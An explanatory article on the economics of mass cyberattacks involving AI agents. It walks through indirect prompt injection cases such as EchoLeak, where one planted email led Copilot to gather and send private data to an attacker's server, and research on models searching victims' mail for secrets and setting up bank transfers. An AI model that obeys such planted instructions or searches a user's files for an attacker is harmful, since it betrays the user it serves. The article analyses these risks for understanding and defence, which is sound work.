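# How AI agents change the economics of mass cyberattacks

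## Assistants that read strangers' messages, and what attacking them costs

An agentic assistant is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, such as those for reading email, searching files or sending messages. It uses a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists web browsing, trip planning and help with shopping among the tasks these assistants now do, often with access to data in the user's other apps.

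Strangers write much of what an assistant reads. Anyone with the right address can put text into an inbox, and anyone can post a review or publish a web page. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails. One email, from an attacker, misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them off. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that an assistant reads, and these lead it to act for the attacker instead of the user. The "prompt" is the text that a model receives. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something that it will later read. A hijacked assistant is a victim's own assistant that is following an attacker's planted instructions.

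An attacker who wanted to go through thousands of private mailboxes once needed people to read them. If one message can make thousands of assistants act against their users, the assistants do the reading, and each already has permission to open the files.

### Why a model mixes up instructions and text

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is a command, so the database engine can never treat the rest as one. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this older attack, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

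The comparison with SQL injection may mislead people, though. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no separate input for commands. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, a 2026 paper, also notes that every token, whether it came from the user or from a retrieved document, passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of a model that lets each token affect how it processes the others.

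Developers use special markers to show the model where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and they train it to give the user's words more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) point to one reason they fall short. The team wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the label. Because nothing else differed between the passages, the probes could learn only what the label did to the model. The team then tested text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. For one model, the probes gave an average probability of 87.6 percent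 that the text was a user's and 9.3 percent that it was tool output, so the model went mostly by how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, those that caused the most confusion, as measured by the probes, succeeded far more often than those that caused the least.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a three-step proof that better training cannot remove the problem altogether, at least for models that process trusted and untrusted text together.

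The first concerns telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose a detector sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted source, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ. It is 0 when they are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best detector errs 1 percent of the time. Some overlap is certain at the point where text enters the model, since words like "you" and "should" occur in instructions and in ordinary text alike, and the model turns each word into the same string of numbers wherever it occurs.

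The second step is that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that decide whether to call a tool. The third is that training covers only a finite number of the endless forms the same content can take. Pant and colleagues conclude that no safeguard purely inside such a model can guarantee that planted text will never affect a decision about tools.

The proof has limits that matter when estimating costs. It only assumes that the overlap exists deeper in the model, where each word's representation also reflects its context. The lack of a guarantee also tells us little about how often attacks succeed. A model that failed once in a billion messages would satisfy the theorem but be of little use to a thief. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow. So there are good reasons to expect that some attacks will always get through,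 but how many do has to be measured. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that in most of the cases the company knows of, the attack fails because the model refuses.

### Three abilities that data theft needs

Misleading an assistant does an attacker little good if the assistant has nothing worth taking or no way to pass it on. Willison names three abilities that must come together in one system before somebody can use it to steal data:

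- access to private data, such as the user's email or files;
- exposure to text that outsiders can write;
- a way to send data out.

To exfiltrate private data, which means moving it to a place the attacker can read, an attacker needs an assistant that has access to the data, reads content the attacker can influence, and has an outbound channel. An outbound channel is any means by which the assistant can send data beyond its user's control. Examples include sending email, making a web request, and loading an image from somebody else's server, since the request itself can carry information. OpenAI describes much the same thing in two parts, a "source" through which the attacker influences the system and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it.

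These are ordinary abilities, and an assistant without them would not be much use. An email account alone provides all three, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that could read public comments anyone can post, open the user's private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Users can also create the combination by accident, by adding one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Vendors can't easily fix this because they didn't choose which tools to combine.

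Willison counted fourteen cases of this kind in commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude app. Researchers reported the flaws, and vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. They usually did so by closing the outbound channel, so the models still tended to follow planted text.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case came in June 2025. The start-up Aim Security had found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, and named it EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim does not have to click on anything.

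The attacker needed to send only one email, and the recipient did not have to open it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the theft began when the recipient later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned. Copilot then retrieved the email as relevant, followed its instructions, gathered private information and sent it to the attacker's server.

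Aim Labs, which found the attack, reported in *EchoLeak* that it could have leaked anything in the model's context, the text the model is working with at that moment. That included the user's whole chat history with Copilot, any documents or messages Copilot had fetched from the organisation's systems, and the names of the user and the organisation. Aim Labs thought any organisation with Copilot's default settings had very likely been at risk.

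The attack is fairly called "zero-click" because the recipient did not have to do anything with the email, but the term can mislead readers about how many people one mailing would have hit. The attack would have worked only if the recipient asked Copilot about the right subject, and the attacker could not choose when that happened. The number of emails sent is therefore an upper limit on the number of thefts, and the actual number could have been much lower.

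Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported harm from it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the team found the flaw in January, and that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Microsoft applied the finished fix on its own servers, so customers had to do nothing. A mass attacker who finds a flaw in a centrally run assistant can therefore reach every customer at once, but can also lose access to all of them after a single repair.

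It did not end the problem in Copilot. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* reported three more zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot, which the security company Cato Networks had found. Microsoft had closed them between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and Cato knew of no real attack that had used them. The researchers, the same team behind EchoLeak, said that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). Criminals are at least interested in the general idea, since the security firm Barracuda has found real phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026).

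### Fixed, marginal and average cost

What would an attack like EchoLeak have cost a criminal? The answer depends on three quantities from elementary economics. The fixed cost is what an attack costs to prepare, however many people the attacker then uses it on. The marginal cost is what it costs to attack one more victim. The average cost is the total divided by the number of victims. If preparation costs F, each victim costs a further c, and there are n victims, then

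average cost = F/n + c.

If an attack costs $10,000 to prepare and has 10,000 victims, preparation costs $1 per victim. Adding $50 of labour for each victim raises the average cost to $51 and the cost of the campaign to $510,000. If each victim adds only one cent instead, the average cost is $1.01 and the campaign costs $10,100.

The gap between the two attacks depends heavily on the number of victims. An attack's cost curve shows how the cost per victim changes with that number.

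| Victims | Preparation per victim | Average cost with $50 of labour each | Average cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $150 | $100.01 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $51 | $1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $50.01 | $0.02 |

With a hundred victims, the cheaper attack costs about a third less. With a million, it costs two cents per victim, while the labour-intensive attack still costs $50 because each additional victim requires more labour. Nearly all of the cheaper attack's cost is preparation, so the attacker has a strong incentive to spread that cost over as many victims as possible before somebody fixes the flaw.

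Gruss told Goldman that the team behind EchoLeak spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally. For an attacker, three months of skilled preparation would be a fixed cost, the same for ten victims as for ten million.

The figures above are costs per person attacked, and an attack can fail. If one attempt in a hundred works, $1.01 per person attacked becomes $101 per successful theft. An attacker with a low marginal cost can tolerate many failures, but each one still adds to the cost of a successful theft.

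Someone other than the attacker may also pay part of the cost of an attack. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. Processing them cost the assistant's side about $500, or roughly eight cents an email, while the senders paid almost nothing. If a message did fool an assistant, the assistant's user or the company that runs it would also pay for the computing used in the theft.

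In the example, the $50 pays for a person to go through a victim's files, recognise what is valuable and copy it. A hijacked assistant might do that job at the victim's expense, which would save the attacker the $50. Somebody must still find a flaw, get messages delivered and turn the stolen files into money.

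## What limited mass attacks before AI agents

Long before AI assistants existed, criminals could send a message to millions of people for almost nothing, and many of those people neglected basic precautions. Yet in 2010, with close to two billion people online, only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), and other researchers followed. Their explanations all concern the resources an attack takes, especially people's time.

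### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows. The total cost of a scalable attack grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Spam is the usual example. Once the spammer has the equipment, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, such as finding out about a person and writing to them under a believable pretext. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then

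scalable attack: C(2N) < 2 × C(N)

targeted attack: C(2N) = 2 × C(N).

The reward from either kind is

R = N × Y × V,

where Y is the yield, meaning the share of the people attacked who fall for it, and V is the average amount the attacker gets from each of them. Profit is the reward minus the cost.

Herley takes a real spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800 and assumes the spammer broke even, so the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could attack 386 people, while the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

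To earn as much as the spammer, who reaches more people, the targeted attacker needs a higher yield, more valuable victims or both. The advantage in yield multiplied by the advantage in value must at least equal the spammer's advantage in reach. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker whose victims are worth 1,000 times as much still needs ten times the yield.

A higher success rate alone is unlikely to make up for reaching far fewer people. Herley cites an experiment in which ordinary phishing emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 percent. That is 4.5 times as many, which does little for an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. Mass attacks also hurt targeted attackers by flooding the criminal market with stolen passwords and infected computers. The prices of these goods fall, while an hour of work on each victim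 costs as much as before.

The targeted attacker's remaining option is to pick richer victims, which works only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley thinks attackers are fortunate in this respect, because wealth and fame are both very concentrated. He puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent. The exact figure matters less than the fact that a small minority pulls the average far above what most people have.

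A targeted attacker wastes time on anyone worth less than the average user. Herley concludes that "most users never experience most attacks". Even careless users escape because they aren't worth an hour of an attacker's work.

A spammer could personalise emails and get some of the benefits of both methods only if the personalisation cost almost nothing. In Herley's example each email earns $0.000008, so multiplying the yield by 4.5 would add less than three thousandths of a cent per email. Paying a worker even to glance at the recipient's name would cost far more. Herley therefore argues that a scalable attack has to be automated from beginning to end. People of ordinary means faced mainly crude attacks because the labour of searching their files would have cost more than the contents were worth to an attacker. A hijacked assistant might remove that protection.

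### What 350 million spam emails earned

Researchers had observed the campaign in Herley's example from the inside. Spammers don't publish their sales figures, so for *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) joined a working botnet called Storm to find out how many spam emails it takes to make a sale. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions from their servers through relay computers to thousands of "worker" machines, which sent out the spam.

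The researchers ran eight infected machines that Storm used as relays. They changed some of the links in the instructions passing through, so people who clicked reached the team's copies of the spammers' websites. One copy was an online pharmacy that took no payment. Another offered a program that only reported that it had been run, whereas the spammers' version would have infected the visitor's computer. The researchers argued that this harmed nobody, because Storm would have sent the same emails anyway.

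The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that reached a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

This is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The true rate may be even lower, because the team counted a sale whenever a visitor clicked on "Checkout", and some of the 28 might have changed their minds at the payment page.

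Most of the emails never reached a mail server, and spam filters stopped many of the rest. In the team's test accounts, Hotmail let none of the pharmacy emails into the inbox and Gmail let through about seven in every 100,000. About one in 376 visitors to the site tried to buy something.

The 28 shopping baskets totaled $2,731.88. At the time, spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, so hiring one to send the whole campaign would have cost about ten times what it brought in. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, on machines they had already infected, and so paid no such fee. The team also estimated that the eight relays handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's spam. Across the whole network, the pharmacy emails might have earned about $7,000 a day. A tiny conversion rate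 could therefore support a business only if the sender could send email for far less than the market price.

Spam that asked for something other than money succeeded more often. Two other campaigns invited people to download what looked like software for viewing an electronic postcard or a joke. About one email in 265,000 led somebody to run the program in one campaign, and about one in 178,000 did in the other. Conversion rates varied roughly seventyfold across campaigns that the same botnet sent within weeks of each other. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other settings, and the rates certainly don't carry over to AI assistants, because an attack on an assistant can work without the assistant clicking a link or buying anything.

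### Why false leads are expensive

Emailing millions of people costs a scammer almost nothing, but in many frauds the scammer then has to deal with everyone who answers. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune, and those who fall for it end up sending money. Each reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls, and a person who becomes suspicious partway through has used up the scammer's time without paying anything.

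Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats such false leads as the scammer's main problem. Suppose a share d of the population is viable, meaning that attacking one of these people brings a net gain of G. Attacking anyone else loses C, the cost of the attempt. Attacking everybody then earns, on average per person,

d × G − (1 − d) × C.

This is above zero only if

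d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred is a viable victim, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs for the attack to be profitable. If failures cost nothing, even one viable victim makes the attack profitable. Spammers are roughly in this position.

As an invented example in which viable victims are rare, suppose a scammer can email a million people, of whom 100 would eventually pay, each bringing a net gain of $2,000. Each false lead costs $20 in labour. The break-even density of viable victims is 20/2,020, or about one in 101, but the actual density is one in 10,000. The scammer would lose money by corresponding with everyone, and so needs a first email that puts most people off. Suppose a believable email draws replies from 80 of the viable people and 1 percent of the others, while a ridiculous one draws replies from 50 of the viable people and 0.1 percent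 of the others.

| Whom the scammer corresponds with | Viable victims | False leads | Gain | Cost of false leads | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | $200,000 | $19,998,000 | −$19,798,000 |
| Those who answer the believable email | 80 | 9,999 | $160,000 | $199,980 | −$39,980 |
| Those who answer the ridiculous email | 50 | about 1,000 | $100,000 | about $20,000 | about $80,000 |

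In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that a ridiculous email finds fewer victims than a believable one but is the only one of the two that makes money. Most people have heard of the scam and laugh at an email about a Nigerian fortune, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay. If the email were believable, the scammer would have to pick these people out of many more replies by hand, and that work would cost more than the scam earned.

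He also works out how selective an attacker should be. In one of his examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and an attacker shown one viable and one non-viable person picks the viable one 90 percent of the time. When one person in ten is viable, the most profitable plan is to attack about 82 percent of the viable people and 18 percent of the rest. When only one in a hundred is viable, the best plan reaches 34 percent of the viable people. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

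Attackers could escape this by getting better at spotting victims, but they learn to do that from past successes, which are few when victims are rare. They can also run out of money before they find a victim. An attacker who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 37 percent chance of spending $20,000 without finding a victim, and would not know whether the plan was flawed or they had just been unlucky.

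Victims are also safer when they are vulnerable to different attacks. In one of Herley's examples, the best plan reaches 34 percent of the viable people. If those people are divided into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, the share worth attacking falls to about 2 percent, even though just as many people are vulnerable.

Herley's explanation of why scammers mention Nigeria is less certain than his arithmetic. He shows that 51 percent of the emails on a website that collects scams mention Nigeria and another 34 percent mention some other West African country. As Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects, these figures show what scammers send, not which emails persuade anyone. Perhaps beginners copy an old format, mostly without success, while a few better emails make the money. That would undermine the claim that the wording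 is a filter, but the break-even condition would still hold for any attack in which failed attempts require labour.

### Attacks that are possible but not worth making

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone who attacks a whole population has to choose a method that is profitable on average across all targets, including those on whom it fails. They therefore reject, for mass attacks, the common starting point of security advice that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That idea is sensible against one determined enemy, who can keep trying until something works.

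Their example is a dog's name. Some people use one as a password or security answer, so knowing it would occasionally let an attacker into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. In a made-up case where each name cost ten cents to discover and one in 100,000 opened an account with $1,000 in it, the attacker would spend $100,000 to collect $10,000.

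The people with those ten accounts are easy to rob, but nobody robs them because most other people are poor targets for the same method. In this example, they would stop being safe if discovering each name cost less than one cent. The argument covers only attackers who want to profit from many strangers. It doesn't apply to a jealous former partner, who already knows the dog's name, or to a spy, who might spend $100,000 to get into the right account.

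The cost of preparation can also stop an attack. Attackers often break into computers using an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in a program. Writing one is a fixed cost. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) show in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that when this cost is large, attackers do better to keep using the exploits they have and put off developing new ones. The model predicts that mass attackers will prefer to exploit only one flaw in each version of a program.

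Suppose an exploit costs $10,000 to develop and earns the attacker five cents for each computer it breaks into. The attacker already has one that works on 900,000 of the million computers running a program. A second exploit, for another flaw in the same version, would break into 50,000 of the remaining computers and earn only $2,500, so it isn't worth developing. Later, 400,000 owners install a new version on which the old exploit fails. An exploit for the new version would earn up to $20,000, so the attacker now has a reason to develop one.

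The evidence fits this fairly well. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci (2015) examined records from the security company Symantec of attacks on more than a million real computers. For each version of a program, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks. An exploit typically lasted two years before another replaced it. The rate of new exploits depended on how often the software changed, rather than on how long people had known about a flaw.

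### The flood of software flaws in 2026

If criminals often leave possible attacks unused, a sudden rise in the number of known flaws should not cause an equal rise in the number they exploit. The year 2026 provided an approximate test, because finding flaws had become much easier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November ("CVE" is the public numbering system for software flaws). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing".

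By VulnCheck's figures, the share of recorded flaws known to be exploited stayed at about 1.4 percent. Herley or Allodi would have expected a share this small. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) likewise find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with serious effects.

But the number of exploited flaws has grown because the total number of flaws has grown while the share exploited has held steady. A 1.4 percent share works out to about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and about 1,400 so far in 2026, with almost seven weeks of the year left. If attackers needed only a fixed number of exploits, regardless of how many flaws were available, the share would have halved. Because it did not, the low percentage is little comfort to defenders, who have about twice as many exploited flaws to worry about as a year earlier.

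These numbers are rough. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, omits the ratio of exploited to published flaws, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws without any change in what attackers do. If many of the additional records are trivial, a steady overall share could hide a rising share among serious flaws. Catalogues of exploited flaws also record when a flaw was listed, and exploitation may have begun well before then. Attackers have also had less time to exploit the flaws of 2026. On the other hand, companies may have become better at noticing attacks, which would raise the count of exploited flaws. That count also doesn't measure how many people each attack harmed.

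As of mid-2026, flaws had become easier to find but did not seem to have become equally easy to exploit. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people more to find flaws than to exploit them. Publicly available exploits were also increasing, but more slowly than flaws. VulnCheck's staff review exploit code posted online, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they had gone through more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40 percent higher than in 2025, when they reviewed just over 20,000. The figure partly reflects how fast the staff work, and they rejected many of the items, most often for containing no exploit code.

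Among flaws that attackers exploit, 71 percent of exploitation now starts within a week of the flaw becoming public, according to data from the security company Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The prediction that attackers are slow to take up new flaws has therefore held up less well.

In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use to keep patient records. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of those flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, on six of the new flaws and two older ones.

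The attackers ignored more than nine in ten of the new flaws, as the work-averse model would suggest. But they hardly delayed, and they used more than the one flaw per version that it predicts, though several independent attackers might each have picked a different one. These findings don't contradict the model's reasoning that attackers wait because exploits are expensive to develop. If that cost falls, attackers should develop more exploits and do so sooner.

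## Why a hijacked assistant could lower the cost per victim

Herley's targeted attacker had to spend an hour on each victim, and most people weren't worth an hour. With a hijacked assistant, the victim's own software might do that hour's work. The claim that this makes mass theft cheap rests on four premises:

1. One message works on many assistants.
2. A hijacked assistant can find what is valuable in its user's files.
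3. The findings reach the attacker without human labour.
4. The attacker can turn them into money.

Each premise affects a different part of the cost. Suppose an attacker sends a message to n people and it works on a share p of them. Preparation costs F and sending one message costs m. Searching one victim's files and getting the findings back costs s. Cash-out, which means turning stolen data or access into money the attacker can keep, costs k. Only messages that work lead to a search, so

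cost per successful theft = (F/n + m)/p + s + k.

The first premise is about n and p. The second and third together amount to assuming that s is close to zero. The fourth is about k.

If an attacker spends $10,000 on preparation and sends a message to a million recipients at one cent each, and it works on 1 percent of them, preparation and sending cost $2 per theft. Before cash-out, the total cost per theft is $52 if a worker spends $50 worth of time searching each victim's files, but remains $2 if a hijacked assistant does the searching.

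That is a saving of 96 percent, but it depends on the other two premises. If cash-out costs $30 per victim, the total falls from $82 to $32, a saving of only 61 percent. If the message works on only one person in 10,000, preparation and sending alone cost $200 per theft, and saving $50 of labour makes little difference. The first and fourth premises therefore need their own evidence, on success rates and on what thieves can earn. Researchers have tested parts of the second and third, mostly with models that the attacker would control.

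### Finding what is valuable

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and making the most of each one. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, is a uniform attack. It does the same thing to everybody, because nearly everybody wants their files back. Many victims probably have something on their computers that they would pay more to keep private, but finding it would take a person's time. The paper expresses an attack's value as

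value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit.

An attack tailored to what each victim has raises the profit per exploit. If a language model does the reading, an attacker might be able to tailor attacks and still target many victims. The second premise therefore affects income as well as cost.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether models can do this reading. They used half a million emails that 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had sent and received. They first looked for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers, and compared language models with a conventional tool that companies use to find such data. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95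 percent correct.

The conventional tool processed all the emails for $1.50, or one cent per employee. The language models searched better, but the cheapest suitable ones cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. The team calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password were worth more than 40 cents to the attacker, or a card number more than $4.48, assuming that filtering out false positives cost nothing.

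The second Enron test required inferring people's relationships, which a search for number patterns cannot do. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails at once and prompted it to describe the people that employee wrote to. From clues spread over many messages, it inferred that one trader was having an affair with a coworker. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, a lot for software but much less than a person would charge to read several thousand emails.

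A mass attack would also reach people who write in many languages. The team translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total. The language model's count varied by no more than 6 percent between languages.

Models can also search pictures, though the results depended heavily on where the pictures came from. Among 540 photos from one researcher's phone, models found relatives' dates of birth and addresses, and medical information on a scanned invoice. In a million random images from a public collection, a model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. At about one cent per image, that search cost roughly $10,000, or more than $800 for each genuine document. Private inboxes and personal phones are much better places to look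 than the open web, and assistants have access to them.

The Enron figures don't apply to modern mailboxes because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, people now send passwords by email far less often. The comparison between tools therefore matters more than the number of passwords. The affair is a single case, so it doesn't show how often models find or miss damaging secrets. The emails had also been public for two decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

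The researchers also gave the model the emails and asked it a direct question, whereas a hijacked assistant is in the middle of a task for its user, may retrieve only part of the mailbox, and may refuse. The test therefore shows that a model can recognise valuable material, but not how often a hijacked one would. But vendors build assistants to search their users' files well, and models have improved greatly since early 2025, so ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

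### Getting the findings back

Once a hijacked assistant has found data and has an outbound channel, it can send the data without any labour from the attacker. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot itself sent the data to the attacker's server. It is harder to establish whether an attack can do more than send data and continue through several steps without supervision.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Ransomware 3.0* that contains instructions in everyday language instead of the finished malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. A language model writes the code during the attack. The model surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, encrypts, copies or destroys them, and then writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. The attacker gives up control once the program starts. They expect that criminal groups could use such software on "lower-value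 targets that were previously uneconomical", the people Herley had thought were safe.

The prototype covers only the middle of a crime. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, and they left out negotiation and payment. The first and fourth premises concern these missing stages. The models also refused some requests to copy out or destroy files.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a model could work unattended on a website where the victim had already logged in. On an international bank's site, the model went through the menus and forms to set up a $500 transfer. This took 11 clicks and seven text entries, and cost about $3 in computing. For simplicity, the researchers passed the model's commands to the browser by hand, but software could easily do this. The bank would have stopped the theft because it asks customers to confirm payments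 to new recipients with a second device or code.

The third premise therefore looks sound for sending data. It is weaker when the attacker must get past a check that involves the victim or decide which findings to act on.

### Who pays for the search

In both of these studies, the attacker pays for the model. An attacker-run agent, meaning one the attacker operates and pays for, differs from a hijacked assistant in several ways that affect cost.

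| | Hijacked assistant | Attacker-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the computing | The victim or the assistant's vendor | The attacker |
| How it reaches private files | It already has the user's permission | It must break in or use stolen access |
| What the attacker can do if a run fails | Little, except send another message | Correct it or start again |
| Who can keep records of the run | The assistant's vendor | The attacker, and the model's provider if the model runs on a provider's servers |

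A complete run of the *Ransomware 3.0* prototype cost about $0.70 at commercial prices. By Herley's definition this is still a targeted attack, because running it on twice as many victims costs twice as much, but the cost per victim is tiny compared with that of an hour of labour. With a hijacked assistant, somebody else pays for the search, so the attacker's bill for searching doesn't grow with the number of victims, and the search becomes scalable in Herley's sense.

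The value of this to an attacker depends on the price of computing, which is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test for AI models has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five such tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates an average fall of 47 percent per quarter since 2023.

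If the cost of reading an Enron employee's emails fell at the same rate, it would have dropped from $20 in May 2025 to about 43 cents 18 months later. That may overstate the drop. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Two years after a level is first reached, the fall has slowed to 4.7-fold a year, which would have brought the $20 down to about $2. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, which would put the cost between those two figures. The price of answering benchmark questions is also only a rough guide to the cost of reading someone's email.

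In the example at the start of this section, the message worked on 10,000 people. Paying workers to search their files at $50 per victim would cost $500,000. An attacker-run agent could search the same files for $4,300 to $20,000, and using hijacked assistants would cost the attacker nothing. Nearly all of the saving comes from replacing people with software, whoever pays for the software. As computing gets cheaper, the free computing from a hijacked assistant saves the attacker less.

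A hijacked assistant's more lasting advantage is that the victim has already given it access to their mailbox. An agent run by the attacker can read a mailbox cheaply, but it has to get into it first. The economic case for hijacking assistants therefore depends mostly on how much it costs to gain that access with a planted message, compared with stealing a password or breaking into a server.

Attacker-run agents may also reduce the fixed cost of attacks by searching for flaws. Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions for $270. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three serious. That is $90 for each serious flaw, but people had to check all 54 reports by hand. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, and the team judged that attacking them would not yet be profitable. They reached the same conclusion about all the attacks they tested in 2025.

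### What attacker-run agents have done

Criminals have since used such agents. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one operator had used its AI to extort at least 17 organisations. That is a lot of victims for one person, though far fewer than a mass mailing reaches.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for red teaming, in which organisations hire people to test their systems by attacking them. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the officials said that attackers combined this software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The effects on victims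 ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

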